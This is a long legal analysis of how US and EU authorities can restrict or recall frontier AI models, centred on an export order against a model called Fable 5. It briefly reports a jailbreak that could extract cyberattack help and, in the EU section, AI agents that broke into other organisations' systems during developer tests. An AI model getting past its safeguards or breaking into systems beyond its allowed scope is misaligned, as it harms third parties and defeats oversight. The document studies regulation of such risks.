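Commerce has a more promising argument based on the models' output. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could itself be technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Suppose a user in Minsk gets Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to explain how to build a controlled intrusion tool. The explanation is sent to Belarus, much as it would be if an American engineer had emailed it. This argument applies whether or not the user has also received the model.

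This argument covers only a small share of what people ask a model. A translated contract or a corrected spreadsheet is not technology in this sense. Even an answer to a security question might not qualify. The EAR's test is whether the information is "required" for the controlled item, while ECRA uses the word "necessary", and a court might read the regulation more narrowly than the statute. The patches and test scripts in the Amazon report, which mostly concerned known flaws, would be doubtful cases.

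Lutnick also did not write his order this way. He required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. Access to the model gives a user only potential access to dangerous information, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

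To justify a ban on all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic could not block those answers. That depends on how well the classifiers worked against people who knew the jailbreak, which neither side has settled in public. If the classifiers worked, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available and blocked only the controlled answers. Commerce's argument is stronger for Mythos 5, because its partners had fewer safeguards and used it for security work, so a foreign user could have received controlled information without a jailbreak.

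### Controlling any use of the model

Commerce seems to have taken the broadest view, that any use of the model counts as exporting it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Axios quoted, is good evidence for this. The organisations it exempted from the licence requirement used a hosted model and, as far as anyone has reported, never received the weights. They would have needed the exemption only if Commerce counted their use as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere usage.

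For years BIS had told companies nearly the opposite. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a customer who uses software on a remote server, without receiving the software or its source code, has not received an export. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on those opinions, and BIS still has them on its website. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the bureau's earlier guidance: "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

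Commerce could reply that a frontier model provides more than computing capacity. A cloud customer in 2009 rented a processor and supplied the program, whereas a Fable 5 user also gets the model's skill. That difference is real, but the answer is still what crosses the border, so the reply is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for controlling every use.

The government could also argue that access might leak the technology gradually through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains a model on Fable 5's answers to imitate it. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code. Even so, the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier than reconstructing a large program. But distillation takes a huge number of questions,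 so it would justify a limit on bulk querying much more readily than a ban on someone who asks ten questions a day.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further, writing that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*; an API lets other software use a model). Lutnick forbade unlicensed *exports* of the models. If answering a prompt is not an export, the order did not forbid it, and Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights in the country and away from foreign staff. This narrow reading makes the order easier to defend, but it would have let Fable 5 keep running. A broader reading that counts answering a prompt as an export would explain the shutdown, but it gives "export" a new meaning. Anthropic probably did not test the narrow reading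 because the letter threatened swift criminal penalties.

#### The remote-access bill

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this authority.

That inference deserves only moderate weight. Only one chamber passed the bill, more than seven years after Congress enacted ECRA, and legislators sometimes spell out a power to remove doubt. BIS's conduct is better evidence. According to WilmerHale, the bureau pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. Its lawyers would therefore find it awkward to tell a judge that BIS had the power all along.

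#### Published software

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this as software that has spread widely, and suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exclusion. But Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 without giving anyone the software, which is an obvious problem for that argument.

Still, Commerce can treat access to Fable 5 as an export only if access releases the model. Anthropic can then invoke the exclusion by saying that it had already released Fable 5 to the whole public three days before the letter. Commerce might answer that a service with terms of use and safeguards is not a publication, which seems reasonable. Anthropic could not make the same argument for Mythos 5, because only selected partners could use it. The exclusion fits open-weight models far better, since anyone can download them. Export controls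 may therefore have the least legal force over open-weight models, which a government also cannot recall in practice.

### How the two cases compare

The export attorney Dilyn Loveless calls the government's case persuasive. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), she argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. In her view, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed exports first and argue about the technical merits later.

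Several points strengthen her argument. The statute mentions control by letter, and the military-intelligence provision requires only an unacceptable risk. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. The old cloud opinions are an agency's reading of its own rules, which it may change, and they predate any hosted service that could produce a working exploit on request. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

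But the government has to show both that the model is a controlled item and that using it is an export. It also has to show either that a military-intelligence risk justifies requiring a licence for the entire foreign public, or that it identified frontier models without leaving a public record. Each of these points is arguable, but they are unlikely to all be right. A change of position by BIS would also ordinarily call for an explanation, and Lutnick gave none.

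The order also fits poorly with the danger that prompted it. The jailbreak would have helped an American criminal as much as a foreign one, yet the order as written left Americans free to use Fable 5. It protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from its foreign ones. Phillips-Robins wrote that the export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products", and the June order looks much more like a product ban than a control on where a product goes. Loveless's case justifies acting quickly against foreign access, but it does not show that foreign access is an export.

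The order probably exceeded the law where it covered ordinary foreign use of Fable 5. Commerce would have had a much stronger legal basis for a letter about the weights of both models, or about controlled cyber information going to the countries in the military-intelligence provision. Neither letter would have taken Fable 5 offline, unless its safeguards were as weak as officials said.

### What has changed since June

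BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, so they rented time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS (2026) announced the interim final rule against this practice on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give customers from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of chips already abroad also needs permission before using them that way. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch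 calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS tied the licence to physical chips that leave the United States or are already abroad, and no chips leave the country when a server in Virginia answers a prompt from Toronto. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for Chinese entities. This is the closest the rule comes to covering models, but the licence still depends on the hardware.

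The rule may still help Commerce in court. According to WilmerHale, BIS now appears to be regulating a service as well as a product, contrary to its own earlier guidance. BIS also claims that its rules have covered the rental of chips to Chinese companies since 2023, which surprised much of the industry. If judges accept that older export rules implicitly covered remote use of chips, Commerce can make the same argument about models. But Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. A new position that BIS took in November is also weak evidence of what the regulations meant in June.

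The November rule also deleted entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could identify the technical features that made a model dangerous and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the list. Developers would then have known which models were covered. By early December BIS appeared to have published neither such a control nor any guidance on when the use of a model counts as an export.

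Congress has not filled the gap. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three export bills to the annual defence act, and it does not name the remote-access bill among them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, also concerns chips. The version described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) would permanently bar China from remote access to the most advanced chips. If the remote-access bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

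Lutnick ended the licence requirement when he withdrew the June controls, but BIS has not given up the power it claimed. In July, Kessler warned the House committee that the bureau could restrict models from companies that don't join the voluntary process for sharing models before release, S&P Global reported.

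## Other American powers, and pressure without an order

An official who doubts that export controls cover a chatbot can consider other federal powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Biden years, names four promising ones besides export controls: the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), consumer-protection law and conditions on federal funding. But its short answer to whether existing powers could support a full licensing system for AI is "no". Stopping one model is a smaller task, but none of these powers makes it easy. The table covers the first three powers and, instead of funding conditions, federal purchasing rules.

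| Power | What it allows | Could it stop a deployed model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence contracts first, allocating resources, demanding information | Only indirectly, by giving the developer's servers other work | Governments use it to increase production |
| IEEPA | Banning dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Yes for a foreign company's model; for an American one, only its foreign use | The threat must come largely from abroad |
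| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | Stopping unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes, through a settlement or an injunction | The FTC must prove unlawful conduct, which takes time |
| Purchasing rules | Deciding what agencies buy and on what terms | Only on government systems | The public keeps access |

### Federal powers written for other purposes

Under the Defense Production Act, the President can make companies put certain contracts first and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Congress has defined national defence broadly, and official guidance extends these powers to cyberattacks. A determined official might therefore order a developer to use its computing power for something other than a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI calls a similar scheme unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration had used the allocation power since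 the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators.

The Defense Production Act is more useful for showing that a danger exists. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it to collect AI developers' safety test results, under an order that President Trump later revoked. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only to September 2025, so an official would need to rely on a later extension.

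IEEPA avoids the main legal problem with the June order. Once the President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions under the act routinely cover services, so the government would not have to prove that answering a prompt is an export. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban sales in the United States of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and then to stop its updates. The department could probably treat a Chinese company's hosted model the same way.

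Using IEEPA against Fable 5 would have been harder. The President could have forbidden Anthropic to serve foreigners, which would have shut the model off for everyone, as in June. But the legal theory would again not have covered American criminals. Anthropic could also have invoked IEEPA's protection for "informational materials", which federal judges partly relied on when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

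The FTC has already made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built from children's data. In both cases the offence was obtaining the data improperly, and the FTC did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

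The case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is a closer precedent. In 2023 the FTC accused it of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, leading staff to wrongly treat customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC could similarly accuse a developer of selling a model with unreasonably weak safeguards, or of lying about how strong they were. For the first charge, it would have to show that substantial injury was likely, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. With a jailbreak, the injury also depends on someone else committing a crime.

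If a company does not settle, the FTC needs a judge to grant an injunction. This makes the FTC poorly suited to emergencies, but it gives the company a hearing first. The FTC is now investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC will compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

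Purchasing rules work quickly because the government is only deciding what to use itself. Examples include the October order against DeepSeek and Trump's instruction in February that agencies stop using Anthropic's products. Officials can also attach conditions to what they buy. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. A model that failed could have lost those customers while staying on sale to everyone else.

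### What the states can do

California's frontier-AI law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

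New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois appears to have taken the same approach and added outside audits.

None of the three laws appears to let a state recall a model. New York came closest. The version its legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. California's agency proposed emergency shutdown powers in November, which suggests the state did not already have them. A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under ordinary consumer law, but would face much the same problems of proof as the FTC.

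For now, the states can mainly contribute evidence. An incident report to California might be the first official sign that a deployed model is dangerous. Even this role is uncertain, because federal lawmakers have not agreed whether to override state AI laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

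### The June executive order

The federal government has mostly influenced releases by asking. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order against Fable 5. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of cyber capability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
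2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

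Developers were already sharing models with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to tests in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The new order added a formal category of covered models and had the NSA decide which models belong in it.

Trump also stated in the order that the review provisions do not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls what followed, including the export controls on Anthropic, a stark contradiction of that promise. This criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and another clause preserves every power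 that agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore use export controls if export law allowed it. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so officials treating the review as compulsory would not by itself give a developer grounds to sue.

Just Security points out that Trump cited no AI statute as the basis for the order and that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without one. An agency would need another law, such as the export statute, to compel a developer.

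### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release. The public launch was delayed by at least 12 days.

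Accounts differ on how much control officials had. PYMNTS reported that the administration had pressured OpenAI and approved the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. If officials chose the partners, they were acting much like a licensing authority, with far more power than if they had only received a list of names.

Officials made the request without a published procedure because the agencies had not finished designing the review. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve. Khan served the other party, but no published standard contradicts his description.

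### What became of the review framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At the end of the month the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that the government had missed the deadline. The official's account seems more likely, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft and officials went over the finished version with companies on 4 August.

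Few others have seen the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The executive order had classified the testing process, but not the framework itself. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism.

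One known provision of the framework is that it explicitly does not restrict open-weight models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That is realistic, but it leaves the review with no way to deal with a dangerous open model from a developer that never joined. A source told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

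Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The secrecy favors large companies that have read the rules and can plan around them over smaller rivals that may not know whether their next model is covered.

Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn what to try, but they do not need to hide everything. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review.

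### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The June framework covers what happens before release, but the accord also covers models in use. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and deployment
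- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It does not let officials recall a model. If an auditor found a model unsafe, the company's own board would have to act.

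The companies and the government added dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board review by then. It is too early to know whether the audits will be rigorous or whether anyone outside the companies will see them.

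Compulsory rules may follow. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said the group is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Such reports would give officials earlier evidence of danger but no new power to act on it.

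### Is a voluntary review really voluntary?

Critics across the political spectrum say the process is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the June order a de facto system of compulsory preapproval from the start, and cited the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees. The critics' best evidence is Kessler's July warning to companies that stay out of the process.

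Such a threat works even if the developer expects to win in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limited launch costs a developer $5 million a day for 12 days, or $60 million. A recall costs it $20 million a day for 18 days, or $360 million, because customers already depend on the model. Agreeing to the limited launch is cheaper on average if the developer thinks refusing has more than a one-in-six chance of leading to a recall. The June order's doubtful legality hardly changes this calculation, because a judge would have to lift a recall within days to save the developer much.

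Still, not all of the cooperation came from fear. The testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026 predate the export order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that on 2 June OpenAI went further than the government and called for compulsory tests of the most powerful models. It adds that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the voluntary approach.

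Joining also gives a company little protection. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and worked with it to reduce the risks, but still received an export order. The government says it issued the order because Anthropic refused on 12 June to fix or withdraw Fable 5. If so, the pressure comes less from the review than from the requests officials make during or after it.

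The critics are therefore right that specific requests to the leading American developers of hosted models are effectively forced, because those developers have a lot to lose and no safe way to refuse. But the critics overstate the case when they describe all cooperation with government testers as forced. A good test would be a developer that declined a request, released its model and was not punished, but there is no public example of one.

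A developer that felt coerced might have a legal argument under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies with enforcement to make them suppress someone's speech. The developer would have to show that releasing a model counts as speech and that the request carried a threat. Both would be hard to prove, especially the threat if the request was made by phone.

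#### The case for asking first

Defenders of informal cooperation can point out that it is quick and flexible. Officials can get a technical answer the same day they ask, without first working out which statute applies. HSF Kramer suggests that companies facing such controls may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. The GPT-5.6 case seems to support this, since the public launch came within weeks and no existing customer lost a product.

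But the GPT-5.6 request did little harm mainly because it came before the public launch. A formal order at the same stage, limiting GPT-5.6 to the same partners for the same 12 days, would have been no worse for users. The informal request to withdraw Fable 5, however, would have harmed its users as much as an order. Officials therefore have good reason to raise their concerns before release, but they can do so formally.

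Informality also leaves OpenAI's competitors unable to tell what worried the government about GPT-5.6 or what satisfied it, so they cannot prepare. It prevents anyone from checking whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present arrangement.

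Officials could avoid much of this problem by confirming each request in writing within a day or two, with the reason and an end date, and publishing whatever is not secret. They could still make the request by phone first.

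## Powers in the European Union and elsewhere

The European Union has an explicit legal power to recall a general-purpose AI model, which American officials lacked in June 2026. The power comes from the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, and took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had not publicly used it by early December. Several other governments without an AI law have used privacy or internet rules to cut off AI services, but their orders covered only users in their own countries.

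### From an alert to a recall

The Act separates general-purpose models from the products that companies build on them. Under *Article 88*, the Commission has "exclusive powers" over the models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A national regulator concerned about a model can ask the Commission to act but cannot use these powers itself. The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". These developers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

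The conditions in the table come from *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the official text, which the European Commission publishes article by article.

| Step | Condition in the official text |
|---|---|
| The scientific panel sends an alert (Article 90) | "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model |
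| The Commission requests information (Article 91) | The information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| The AI Office evaluates the model (Article 92) | "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", or the aim is "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" |
| The Commission requests measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
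| The Commission imposes a fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently" |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons, so a phone call like Amazon's to the White House would not be enough. The Commission can also act without an alert, starting from a newspaper report or a complaint.

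A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can consult the member states' representatives and either test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows testers to ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and any level of access that the developer's employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do. With that access, European testers could have run the harder tests missing from the Fable 5 dispute.

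The Commission may find it harder to recruit good testers than to get access to models. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with the developer, or with another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. Many people who know how to test frontier models do so under contract to the companies that make them.

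### When the Commission may recall a model

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer take steps to comply with certain duties in the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking a system back or disabling it for those who already have it. These definitions cover AI systems, not models. For a hosted model, however, the difference between withdrawal and recall hardly matters, because cutting off access does both.

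The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". For a recall, the strongest measure, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would therefore let the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to request a better classifier.

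A court would probably not accept that reading. EU institutions must act proportionately, so the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also presents recalls as a way to enforce the developer's obligations. That suggests the Commission needs an actual or suspected breach, and could not recall a model whose developer had complied with the Act. This limit may be weak in practice, because developers of systemic-risk models have a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, and officials could usually describe a dangerous model as a breach of that duty. This would be harder to do if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the danger.

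The article also uses the word "request" for a measure, although ignoring one can lead to a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. But a fine might not always compel a company to obey. A hypothetical developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion a year, €4 billion of them in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or about 55 days of its European sales. If it expected a recall to last a year, paying the fine and staying online would cost it less than the lost sales, unless the Commission fined it again for continuing. Staying online would also put its relations with European customers and regulators at risk, and that risk is probably the stronger deterrent.

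### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may, but does not have to, open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or measures. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers during an Article 93 dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

In the Fable 5 case, such a commitment might have required Anthropic to install its new classifier within two weeks and let the AI Office test it, while the model stayed available. Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies offer changes to settle a case without a formal finding against them. A commitment is more useful than a private promise because, if the company breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen fine proceedings it had closed.

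The Commission prefers to begin even less formally. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they are insufficient. These dialogues could become as opaque as the American requests to OpenAI but, unlike in the American case, a developer that refuses an informal request can read in a published text what the Commission may do next.

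### The developer's rights

*Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they can act at once but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* also notes this exception to the right to be heard beforehand.

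Developers have much stronger protection against a fine than against a recall. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The procedural regulation does not guarantee the 21 days or access to the documents for a company facing only a recall, though losing the European market could cost it far more than a fine. In April 2026 the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission to strengthen the rights of defence in the draft regulation.

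The Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it has been in force since 10 August. Under the regulation, the Commission may order interim measures "on grounds of urgency" before opening fine proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

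This is the closest European equivalent to the June order, and it may be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows withdrawals and that the regulation only sets out how to order them urgently. That answer is plausible, but the Commission did not cite Article 93 as a basis for the regulation.

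The regulation also sets no maximum length for an interim measure, so a company in Anthropic's position might not get an end date, just as Anthropic did not. It would get reasons and a prompt review, neither of which Lutnick's letter provided.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has requested information from developers and threatened further action. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he represents developers that deal with the AI Office. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The Commission sent one, about safety, security and the monitoring of models in use, to developers it has not named. It sent the other to more than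 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked both companies about the break-ins. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

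The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Some reports already call this an investigation. Newsit also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a request to restrict, withdraw or recall any model.

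A formal case would first have to settle whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest its reach over these incidents because it has exemptions for research before a product goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek adds that developers of systemic-risk models must also reduce risks that arise during development, which supports the Commission's position. But a recall would be an odd remedy for an unreleased model, and the Commission would have more use for an order to change how the company tests.

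The ordinary route is also slow. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission got the answers to its October questions about four months later. Staffing may partly explain the delay. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

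### The separate route for AI systems

An AI system is a finished product, such as a program that scores loan applications, and may contain another company's general-purpose model. If the product is dangerous, member state authorities usually act, under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act. A national authority needs "sufficient reason to consider an AI system to present a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights before it evaluates one.

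If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states must take appropriate steps too.

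This procedure is more precise than Article 93. An official has to find a breach before requiring a recall, and both the company and the other governments have deadlines. The Act also has a separate provision for high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, whereas Article 93 leaves unclear whether it covers such models.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises both the model and the product when the same company makes them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If an Italian bank built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the Italian authorities would be responsible for the chatbot and could remove it, but not the underlying model, which the AI Office supervises. National authorities have fewer duties to enforce for now because legislators postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

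### National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Before the AI Act's powers took effect, national regulators cut off AI services under older laws. They acted mostly for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks or other catastrophes, but their cases are the best record of how such orders work in practice.

| Case | Legal basis | Stated reason | Scope | Days until restoration | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
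| Italy, ChatGPT (March 2023) | EU data protection law (GDPR) | No valid basis for training on personal data; no age check | All users in Italy | 28 | Privacy notice, a way to object to training, an age check |
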